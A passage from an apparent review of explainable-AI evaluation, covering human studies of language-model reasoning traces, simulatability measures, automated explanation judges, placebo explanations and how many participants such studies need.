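Palod and colleagues tested whether people can use such reasons to tell right answers from wrong ones. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the advanced entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. One problem asked for the value of an integral and offered four expressions to choose from. The participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, were high-school graduates who knew the basics of these subjects but would struggle to solve the problems. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but not check the answer themselves.

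The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered the problems beforehand, and each participant judged eight of its answers. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger set. The researchers selected the answers so that exactly four of the eight were right. A person who accepted every answer would therefore score 50%, whereas the same person would look like a good judge if the model were nearly always right. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

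Everyone saw the problem and the model's answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25, which differed in what else they saw:

- nothing
- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by another model, similar to what large AI companies show their users
- a justification by a third model, which had received the answer and an instruction to explain why it was correct
- arguments for and against the answer, also by the third model.

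| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw. They accepted the most when they saw the justification and the fewest when they saw the arguments on both sides.

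In the last column of the table, people shown a trace accepted right answers 21.0 points more often than wrong ones. This gap is about the same as with arguments on both sides, and every kind of explanation produced a larger gap than the bare answer. These results do not support the conclusion of Palod and colleagues that traces and justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The trace made people accept more right answers without changing how often they accepted wrong ones, while arguments on both sides made them accept slightly more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

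The main measure in the paper is what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

False trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with the justification, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. Yet Palod and colleagues claim in their introduction that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They acknowledge the higher figure for no explanation in a footnote, and suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject cannot tell right from wrong when they see only an answer. Their suggestion is reasonable, but it implies that the explanations helped.

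All of these differences are uncertain. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, and two such percentages must differ by roughly 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The largest difference in how often people accepted wrong answers is 11.1 points, and the results section reports no significance tests. The study therefore gives good evidence that people accept many wrong answers when they can't check them, but only weak evidence about which kind of explanation is safest.

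When participants said they could not solve a problem, false trust was lowest with the trace, at 43.9%, compared with 45.9% for arguments on both sides and 53.6% for the justification. The experiment was designed to study people in this position, so this result is a further reason not to conclude that arguments on both sides work best.

One published example suggests how those arguments could be improved. The model had solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the solution. Readers unable to do the mathematics can't tell such routine warnings from real objections.

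As with the house prices, the ranking depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a model that answered 90 out of 100 problems correctly, they would judge about 72 answers correctly with the trace, 66 with arguments on both sides and 59 with no explanation. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 correctly. For a model that good, an explanation is useful only if it helps people reject the few wrong answers without making them doubt many right ones, and none of these explanations came close to doing that.

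### The explanation that people found most helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the justifications, 72.4% of the arguments on both sides, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

The justification scored highest, although it could not have described how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. Another model wrote it afterwards, given only the problem and the answer. It is close to a placebo explanation in words. The trace, which R1 produced while working towards its answer, scored lowest, perhaps because it was long and repetitive.

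When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

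### Hiding the answer but not the reasoning

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, hid the model's final answer. They studied trust between members of an online network, not people's trust in AI. The model receives a list of who trusts whom and how much, and estimates how much one member trusts another they have not rated.

Twenty volunteers answered 12 such questions about Advogato, an online community of software developers. Each question appeared twice in their questionnaire, once with only the network and once with a language model's reasoning added. Three models supplied the reasoning, and the researchers spread it across three versions of the questionnaire so that the result would not depend on one model's style. They removed the final answer from the reasoning to encourage the volunteers to read it carefully.

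With the reasoning, accuracy rose by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. Confidence was measured on a four-point scale, so its increase is presumably relative to the level without reasoning, and the increase in accuracy probably is too. For example, a rise in accuracy from 60% to about 77% would then count as 29%.

It is unclear how much the researchers hid. One rule they gave the models in their prompts was that trust along a chain of people equals its weakest link. Suppose Ana trusts Ben at level 3, and Ben trusts Carla at level 2. If the model writes that the weakest link between Ana and Carla is 2, removing the last line, "trust level 2", hides nothing, because people could have copied the answer from the line above.

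The volunteers did not already know these trust rules, so the reasoning may also have taught them how to solve the problems. This is plausible because explanation-only advice helped people learn in the meal experiments. A later set of questions without reasoning would have shown whether the volunteers had learned the rules or copied the answers. Wang and colleagues also do not say in what order the two versions of a question appeared, and people may do better on a question the second time they see it.

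Wang and colleagues compared people's answers with the true trust levels, not with the models' answers, so the study measures whether the reasoning helps people do the task rather than whether they can predict the model. In the main tests, each of the three models judged roughly two-thirds of Advogato relationships correctly, so some of the reasoning probably led to a wrong answer. The paper does not report how people did on those questions. Those results would show whether hiding the answer makes bad reasoning easier to reject.

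### Adjusting for leakage

Deleting the last line is not enough to prevent leakage, so a researcher also has to measure it. Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output, which forward simulation tests.

The observer predicts the model's output for each case under three conditions: from the question alone, from the question and the explanation, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough to get the output right, the case goes into the leaking group. All other cases go into the non-leaking group. The researcher then calculates the benefit of the explanation in each group and takes the plain average of the two, however many cases each contains:

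benefit = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

adjusted score = (benefit in leaking group + benefit in non-leaking group) / 2

In this invented example, 100 explanations seem to help:

| Group | Cases | Right from question alone | Right with explanation too | Benefit in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) | +20 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) | −20 |
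| All cases | 100 | 72 (72%) | 84 (84%) | +12 |

The bottom row alone shows a gain of 12 points, but the adjusted score is (20 − 20)/2, or 0. People did better only when the explanation gave the answer away. When it didn't, they made more wrong predictions than they did with the question alone. The overall figure doesn't show this loss because there were four times as many leaking cases as non-leaking ones.

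The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but does not remove it. If the explanations had made no difference in the non-leaking group, the adjusted score would still have been +10, all of it from leaking cases. The score also becomes unstable when one group is small. With only 20 non-leaking cases, one more correct prediction would raise the score by 2.5 points.

A more basic difficulty is that the method treats two different kinds of explanation alike. "The answer is afternoon" and "the clock on the tower shows three" both reveal the answer to a question about the time of day. But the clock is evidence, and knowing that the model relied on it helps a reader understand how the model reached its answer. Some leakage is unavoidable in a good explanation, because good evidence points to a conclusion.

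Hase and colleagues used a trained language model as the observer and checked this choice in two experiments with people. The same three conditions would work with human observers, but each would need different people, because people can't forget an explanation they have just read. In the study of trust networks, some volunteers would see the reasoning without the network, and the reasoning would count as leaking the model's answer if they could still give that answer.

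### Predicting answers to changed questions

A researcher can largely avoid the problem by asking about a question the explanation does not answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues developed this idea in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) and called it counterfactual simulatability, where a "counterfactual" is a changed version of the original question.

In one example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who uses this explanation to predict the model's answer to "Can penguins fly?" should expect another yes. The researcher then asks the model the same question. If it answers no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation led the reader to predict the wrong answer.

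Chen and colleagues measure two properties. Precision is the share of predictions that match the model's answers, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer:

precision = predictions that match the model / predictions the explanation allows

Suppose the reader predicts yes for sparrows, pigeons, penguins and ostriches, and the model answers yes only for the first two. Two of the four predictions are correct, so precision is 50%. Generality is the variety of questions the explanation applies to. "Eagles have strong wings" might be very precise, but it supports few predictions about other animals. If precision were the only measure, a model could score well with explanations like this.

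Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on multi-step factual questions and on choosing the better of two responses. The precision of the models' explanations was low and did not correlate with their plausibility. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

Colin and colleagues used a similar approach with photographs, removing the explanations before the test. In both designs, people have to apply what they learned to a new case. Background knowledge can still interfere. Most people know that penguins can't fly, so they may predict that the model will answer "no" even when its explanation implies "yes". The researcher has to tell people to predict the model's answer, not the true one, and needs a comparison group that sees the first question and answer without the reasons.

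*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the same language model can give different answers to the same question, and that removing a comma can change the output. A failed prediction may therefore reflect this instability rather than a bad explanation. Researchers can estimate how much of the failure comes from instability by asking the model each changed question several times. If the model gives its most common answer only 90% of the time, even the best possible predictor will be right only about 90% of the time.

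In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues extended the method from yes-or-no questions to longer texts. Explanations helped people predict what a model would include in a news summary, but were much less useful for predicting its medical suggestions. The researchers think the method suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. This seems plausible, because a model's explanation can include a general policy for choosing what goes into a summary, whereas people can infer little about one medical fact from another.

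### Hiding the picture

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. This setup was meant to reflect the situation of blind users, who cannot check the image themselves.

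Some participants also saw scores for the quality of the explanation. One score, visual fidelity, measures how many of the explanation's claims about the picture are true. A language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a clock on the building. A second program answers these questions from the picture, and the score is the share of yes answers.

The other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. The researchers hide any mention of the possible answers in the explanation. A program then estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each of them:

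contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all answers

In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon. Its explanation mentioned a clock but not the time on it, and claimed that the shadows showed the sun at its highest point. Half of the explanation's claims about the picture were true, so its visual fidelity was 0.50. Its support was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost nothing for the other options, so its contrastiveness was about 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is low enough that it would be a useful warning.

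He and colleagues used 100 questions from each of two collections, with 30 participants in each condition. For everyday photographs, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. People accepted wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right ones 5.3 points less often. The accuracy figures exclude "unsure" responses, so part of the gain could come from people becoming unsure about different questions.

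Random scores did not produce the same benefit, so people were responding to the information in the scores. But the results barely changed when the researchers relabeled the same scores, for example as a general "AI confidence". People seem to have treated the score as the probability that the answer was correct, without thinking much about what it measured about the explanation. The program that checked the claims could see the picture, so the score gave participants information they lacked. To find out whether the explanation added anything, the researchers would have needed a group that saw only the answer and the score.

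He and colleagues also tried a score based on the work of Hase and colleagues, on which the noon explanation got 0.98. They treat this high score as a weakness because the answer was wrong. But a high score was appropriate for a measure of simulatability, because anyone who read the explanation would predict that the model had answered "noon". An explanation can help readers predict a model's answer accurately without helping them judge whether the answer is true.

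### Automated judges in place of people

Automated judges, which are programs that score explanations, can process thousands of explanations in the time a person needs for a few. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed five research scientists at large technology companies, two professors and two doctoral students about how they evaluate AI-generated explanations. Three of the nine had evaluated similar texts, such as translations or summaries, but not explanations.

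All nine interviewees said that automated judges were becoming popular. In industry, these judges are almost always the default, because teams have to work quickly and human ratings are rarely feasible outside long-term research. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One professor described having people rate a small part of the data and comparing their ratings with the automated scores. Another interviewee said of the usual practice, "we do not inspect every example", and called sampling "not very satisfactory". Nine interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, but they suggest developers often rely on scores that nobody has checked for the task in question.

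Hossain and colleagues built a tool for inspecting such scores, including the two from He and colleagues. It adds a new score, concept attribution, which is the share of relevant objects in the picture that the explanation mentions. Some of their examples show how the scores can fail.

In one example, a model said that a black shirt was white. Contrastiveness was close to zero, but this doesn't show that the judge caught the error. The program had hidden the colour words to prevent leakage, which left almost nothing in the explanation to distinguish white from black, so a correct explanation might have scored just as badly. When the evidence and the answer are the same word, hiding it leaves the judge with nothing to assess, but showing it lets the judge copy the answer.

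In another example, a model said that a cow and a sheep had a symbiotic relationship, when the correct answer was that they compete. Its explanation received full marks for concept attribution because it mentioned both animals. In a third, a model wrongly said that two solutions had the same concentration of green particles. Its explanation clearly favoured that answer and scored 1.00 for contrastiveness.

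Sixteen people, mostly doctoral students in the field, then searched for problems with the explanations or their scores. In ten minutes, they flagged an average of 2.4 examples with the new tool and 1.7 with a spreadsheet-style display. Hossain and colleagues did not check whether the flagged examples were real errors, so the study shows that the tool helps people find things to question but does not show whether it makes their judgements more accurate.

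### What human data a judge needs

The data needed to validate a judge depend on what its score is supposed to mean. If the score measures whether claims about a picture are true, people who can see the picture should check the same claims. In a study by He and colleagues, experts checked some of the judge's work. The researchers also replaced the program that verified the claims with two smaller models and got similar results. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than the experts' checks, because the models may make the same mistakes.

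If a judge's score is meant to measure how useful an explanation is, it should match what people do rather than how they rate explanations. The relevant behavior is which answers people accept, or what they predict the model will say, with and without the explanation. These people should resemble the intended users. In the exam study, participants rated the justification as most helpful but also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. A judge adjusted to match those ratings would have given the highest scores to the most misleading type of explanation.

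A small random sample will contain few of the cases that matter most, the explanations that mislead people. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 explanations are misleading. A judge flags 40 of these, but also 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so it agrees with the human results on 895 explanations, or 89.5%. A judge that approved everything would agree on 95% without catching any of the misleading explanations. A random sample of 100 would contain only about five misleading explanations, too few to tell these judges apart. The researcher therefore needs to add more cases in which the model was wrong or different scores disagree, and then weight the results to reflect how common such cases are in use.

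Several people should respond to each case, because their disagreement limits how well any judge can do. The researcher also has to collect new human data when applying the judge to another task or to a model with a different writing style. A judge that recognises misleading reasons in short answers about photographs may miss them in a ten-page reasoning trace.

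## What the studies share and what limits them

The seven cases differ in who took part, what they saw and what the researchers measured. The table lists one main study for each case, except for expert panels, where three small reviews with similar designs share a row.

| Case | Judges | Shown | Withheld | Measured | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue maps of the retina (Carmichael and colleagues) | 30 optometrists | Scan, system's diagnosis, tissue map | The five separate maps | Match with the reference diagnosis | An accurate map can mislead trained readers |
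| Heat maps of chest X-rays (Jabbour and colleagues) | 457 hospital clinicians | Case description, X-ray, model's rating, heat map | The heat map, for 231 of them | Diagnostic accuracy | Heat maps gave little protection against a biased model |
| Expert panels (plaque, lung and knee) | Two specialists or reviewers per study | Images and heat maps | Nothing, as far as reported | Opinions of the maps | The maps looked plausible to those reviewers |
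| Image classifiers (Colin and colleagues) | 723 online workers | Example photographs with predictions and heat maps | Prediction and heat map for new photographs | Match with the model's output | Heat maps can reveal reliance on the background, but not every rule |
| Time series (Baer and colleagues) | 200 online participants | Curve and heat map | The classifier's answer, during the test | Match with the classifier's answer | Badly placed highlights make the output harder to predict |
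| Meals (Gajos and Mamykina) | 221 lay people, then 270 more | Two meals and a true fact | The recommendation | Choices with help, then without | People can learn from an explanation they have to use |
| Language models' reasons (Palod and colleagues) | 125 high-school graduates | Exam problem, model's answer, reasons | The correct answer | Which answers people accepted | People accept many wrong answers they can't check |

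The three experiments in the table that showed an explanation without the model's decision all used lay people. The optometrists and hospital clinicians saw both, and no panel study reports hiding the decision. So if explanations worked with meals but not with biased chest X-ray models, the reason could be the hidden decision, the participants, the kind of explanation or the task.

The studies also define a correct answer differently. Participants had to match the classifier's output in the photograph and time-series experiments, but had to give the true answer in the studies of retinas, chest X-rays, meals and exam problems. Averaging the seven results would therefore not give a meaningful measure of how well explanations work.

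### How rare human tests are

Suh and colleagues arrived at their figure of 0.7% with two keyword searches. A professional librarian helped them search Scopus, a large database of research papers, for English titles and abstracts with terms such as "explainable AI", which produced the 18,254 papers. They then searched again, also requiring "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", which left 253. Three people scored each paper. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested an explanation on people.

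Nobody read the remaining 18,001 papers. The figure of 0.7% is correct only if none of them contains a human study, and some almost certainly do. The second search did not include the word "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". It would also have missed one that described radiologists reading scans.

Other counts are higher. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, examined 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11% of the papers and new explanation methods in 77%. They used a language model to read the papers and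 checked only 25 of its answers, 88% of which matched their own.

The figure of 0.7% is best understood as a lower limit, but Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would still be only 7%. Every count supports their main claim that most researchers who present an explanation method never find out whether people understand it.

Some of the 128 human studies were very weak. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants, and several relied on two or three experts. Many researchers simply asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously defective alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors.

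### Missing comparisons and missing details

According to Pičulin and colleagues, most of the 607 papers reported studies that lacked a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, that other researchers could not reproduce, and whose participants and tasks bore little resemblance to real users and applications.

Of the main studies in the table, only the photograph experiment had both a group without explanations and a placebo group. Without a placebo group, a researcher may credit an explanation with a benefit that any extra material would have produced.

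Studies also leave out details that other researchers need to repeat them or work out whom the results apply to. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that many user studies did not report participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI, did not describe the procedure clearly, or did not specify the measures. Collins points out in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that major venues encourage authors to submit study materials but do not require them.

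The developers of an explanation method often run the user study themselves. *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 user studies of heat maps from 52 publications. In just over half of the publications, the study was an addition to a paper about a new technical method. These teams have a reason to want a good result, and a weak comparison makes one more likely. Their findings may still be right, but this incentive makes a missing baseline harder to excuse.

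### Satisfaction and proxy tasks

A well-designed study can still measure the wrong thing. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that neither people's ratings nor their results on a proxy task (a simplified stand-in for the real decision) predicted how well they did on the real decision task.

Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, is a proxy task when the user's job is to make a decision. But it is the real task for an auditor, who may want to know exactly what a model will do with certain inputs. The finding is therefore a reason not to judge decision support by forward simulation, but it doesn't justify abandoning the method.

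Two experiments with placebo explanations show how ratings can mislead. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age to start collecting Social Security, the US public pension. People who start later receive larger monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends mainly on how long they live.

All participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age to file for benefits after each answer. One group saw nothing else. The second group also read a placebo explanation that only restated the answer, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group also read a useful explanation, for example that this person will live a long time, so they should file later to get larger payments. All three groups then answered ten test scenarios without explanations.

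Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used the same three conditions to teach chess tactics. For one puzzle, the placebo explanation was that the recommended move was the most advantageous. The useful explanation was that the move forked the king and rook, attacking both at once. The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so solving one in two moves and 32 seconds scored 1/√64, or 0.125.

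| Test result | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security: average error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
| Chess: average score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In both experiments, people did significantly better with useful explanations than with placebos. The advantage over no explanation is less certain. It was not significant in the chess experiment. In the Social Security experiment, it was significant for the bonuses people earned for answers close to the best age, but not for their average error.

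Satisfaction ratings did not distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. In the Social Security experiment, the two groups' average satisfaction with the AI assistant differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. A researcher who had measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the placebo was just as good.

Other ratings were more informative. In the Social Security test, people who said the explanations had helped them tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32. However, they saw their error after each answer and gave their ratings at the end, so they may have judged the explanations by their results. In the time-series experiment, where nobody learned their test results, self-ratings tracked performance only among people with fully correct maps.

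The chess experiment provides weaker evidence about satisfaction. The ratings did not differ significantly between groups, but with about 30 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Shymanski and colleagues also excluded 44% of the test attempts because people had not finished, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes. If the explanations affected who finished a puzzle, these exclusions could have distorted the comparison of scores.

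The chess results also show why it is important to test people without help. During practice, people with placebo explanations scored significantly higher than people with none. In the test, their average score fell by 21%, the largest drop of the three groups. If the experiment had ended after the practice puzzles, the placebo would have looked useful.

### How many readers a study needs

Suppose people judge 70% of cases correctly without an explanation, and a researcher wants to test whether an explanation raises this to 80%. One group works without the explanation and another works with it.

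Two groups rarely get exactly the same score, even if the explanation does nothing. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one and a 20% risk of missing a real improvement of the size they are looking for. On the normal curve, these risks correspond to 1.96 and 0.842 standard errors. The formula squares their sum, which gives about 7.85.

The required number also depends on how much single judgements vary. For answers that are either right or wrong, the variance is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones. This is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for one group and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the other. Finally, the formula divides by the square of the expected difference, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01:

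judgements per group = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Small improvements take many more judgements to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 judgements per group.

The figure of 290 assumes that every judgement is independent, as if 290 people each judged one case. In practice, each reader judges many cases, and some readers are better than others. A second answer from the same reader therefore adds less information than an answer from someone new. If any two answers from the same reader have a correlation of 0.1 and each reader judges 20 cases, the standard correction is:

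inflation = 1 + (cases per reader − 1) × correlation = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

The researcher then needs 290 × 2.9, or about 840, judgements per group. If each reader judges 20 cases, the study needs 42 readers per group, or 84 in total.

| Cases per reader | Inflation | Judgements per group | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 406 | 81 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 841 | 42 |
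| 100 | 10.9 | 3,161 | 32 |

Giving each reader more cases soon stops helping. With this correlation, a study needs at least 29 readers per group however many cases each one judges, so a panel of two radiologists can't make up for its small size by reviewing more maps.

A correlation of 0.1 between a person's answers may also be too low. In the time-series experiment, the scores of people with fully correct maps had a standard deviation of 23.7 percentage points. The standard deviation would have been about 10 points if everyone had been equally good and each person's 20 answers had been independent. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.22, presumably because some people had worked out how to use the map and others had not. With that correlation, the researcher would need about 75 readers per group instead of 42.

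The exam study had 25 people per group, who each judged eight answers. With a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person, each group's 200 judgements carry as much information as about 118 independent ones, far fewer than 290. This is one reason to put little weight on the study's ranking of explanations.

A study needs fewer readers if each reader works both with and without the explanation, because differences in skill between readers then largely cancel out. Many of the medical reader studies used this design, despite the risk of practice effects.

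The calculation covers variation between readers but not between cases. If 84 clinicians all judged the same ten patients, the result would be precise for those ten but might not hold for other patients. At Moorfields, two unusual patients accounted for most of the additional errors optometrists made with the map, and recruiting more optometrists would not have fixed this.

### Who takes part

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, connect sample size to who is in the sample. People may need different things from an explanation, so a sample has to represent the population the conclusions are about. They give examples of conclusions that go too far and suggest more modest versions, such as writing that the participants did not fully trust algorithms instead of writing that people do not.

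In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed more than 200 user studies and found that most researchers had sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. Most did not consider whether culture might matter. Peters and Carman also examined 30 or more literature reviews, most of which did not mention the problem.

Peters and Carman base their argument for taking culture seriously on psychology studies, which have found that people in Western, mostly individualist countries often explain things differently from people in non-Western, often collectivist ones. They think popular explanation methods probably suit the first group better. This hypothesis is reasonable, but their review shows only that researchers have rarely tested it. Culture might matter a good deal for written reasons, where people have expectations about what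 counts as a good explanation, but it seems less likely to affect whether someone notices a peak under a highlight.

The placebo experiments have the same limitation. Both recruited only US residents, and about 98% of the chess players identified as white.

Participants' lack of expertise is a more immediate problem. Suh and colleagues found that many researchers recruited college students to test explanations intended for doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts. Students can show whether a format is readable, but not whether a doctor would notice that an explanation had highlighted the wrong part of an X-ray.

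### Scoring an explanation by the decision it improves

Even a large study with suitable participants can be hard to interpret if nobody has specified what the explanation is for. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose scoring an explanation by how much it improves a stated decision. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies included explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

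When explanations don't help people in a study, the explanations may have been bad, or the tasks may have left little room for any explanation to help. To tell these causes apart, Guo and colleagues require the researcher to define the available actions, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is, and how good each action is in each state.

In one example, a doctor decides whether a patient should have a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores a fixed value in between, here 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knew nothing about individual patients would average 0.4 by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so the best score without that information is 0.5.

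Now suppose the patients' records divide them into two equal groups, and that 70% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease. The best policy is to order biopsies only for the first group:

best score with records = (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6

The records can add at most 0.1 to the average score, because no doctor who has only this information can average more than 0.6, whatever explanation they see. Guo and colleagues call this maximum gain the theoretic value of explanation. With real hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated it at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without information, so an explanation had room to help on that task.

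An explanation that a program computes from the input and the prediction adds no information about the patient beyond what those two already contain. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it. Such explanations can help people only because people fail to use all the information they have.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, an undated blog post about the work, Jessica Hullman recommends a second check before any experiment. Researchers collect decisions that doctors made without the explanation and estimate how much a perfect reasoner who knew those decisions would gain from also seeing the records. If the gain is small, the doctors' decisions already reflect most of what the records contain, so an explanation can add little. If both checks succeed, the researchers run a randomised experiment and compare the actual improvement with the largest possible one.

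This approach makes a disappointing result much easier to interpret. However, someone has to decide how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed disease, and doctors and patients may disagree. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with many scoring rules when the right one is uncertain.

Explanations can also serve purposes that are hard to measure by whether decisions improve. A commenter on the post argued that radiologists who can be held responsible for a mistake may reasonably avoid a system they can't review, even if it is more accurate than they are. Explanations could make them willing to use the system without improving any single decision.

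A good decision score doesn't show that an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary word-highlighting system would score very well with false explanations, so researchers who want to know how a model works also need to test faithfulness.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers across the field to define what they are explaining, to whom and for what use before they invent more methods. They also want researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute. Only 11% of the papers in their survey formally defined a goal for explanations.

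In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, about 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Although 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, about three-quarters said explanations had helped at least moderately. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to respond. Still, the answers are consistent with the placebo experiments, in which satisfaction was a poor indicator of benefit.

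One objection to calls for more theory is that theory often follows practice. Deep learning, for example, advanced for years before anyone could explain why it worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that developers of deep learning could see their models' predictions improving, whereas developers of explanations have no such sign of progress. The reply is strong, but it supports better measurement more directly than more theory, because researchers don't need a general definition of explanation to measure whether explanations improve doctors' decisions about biopsies.

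Starting from the task can also lead to help that does not explain the model. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes user studies in which popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the real uses that had motivated the methods. In a study related to academic peer review, the researchers highlighted similar passages in a submitted paper and a reviewer's profile. People did better with these highlights than with an explanation of the model or no explanation.

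### Cheap tests as a filter

The best argument for functional evaluation, which Pičulin and colleagues want researchers to rely on less, is that a computer can reject some bad explanations before anyone recruits readers. A developer testing 20 methods with 42 readers for each, plus 42 who see no explanation, would need 882 readers. If computational tests first eliminated 15 of the methods, the developer would need only 252. When the readers are radiologists, this reduction could determine whether the study is possible.

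Randomising a model's weights is a good test for this purpose and would expose the edge detector within minutes. Models with a planted feature, such as the white square in the corner of a knee X-ray, would also work.

Other automated scores are risky as filters. A developer who used the deletion test might discard methods that would have helped people, since some of the least useful maps in the photograph experiments had among the best deletion scores. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend checking that an automated score predicts human performance on a task before using it for that task. They describe such scores as a cheaper complement to human studies rather than a replacement.

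Researchers can screen tasks as well as explanations. Calculating the theoretic value of explanation requires only data and a scoring rule, so they can do it before recruiting participants. If the best possible decision-maker would gain almost nothing from information about individual cases, researchers should choose another task.
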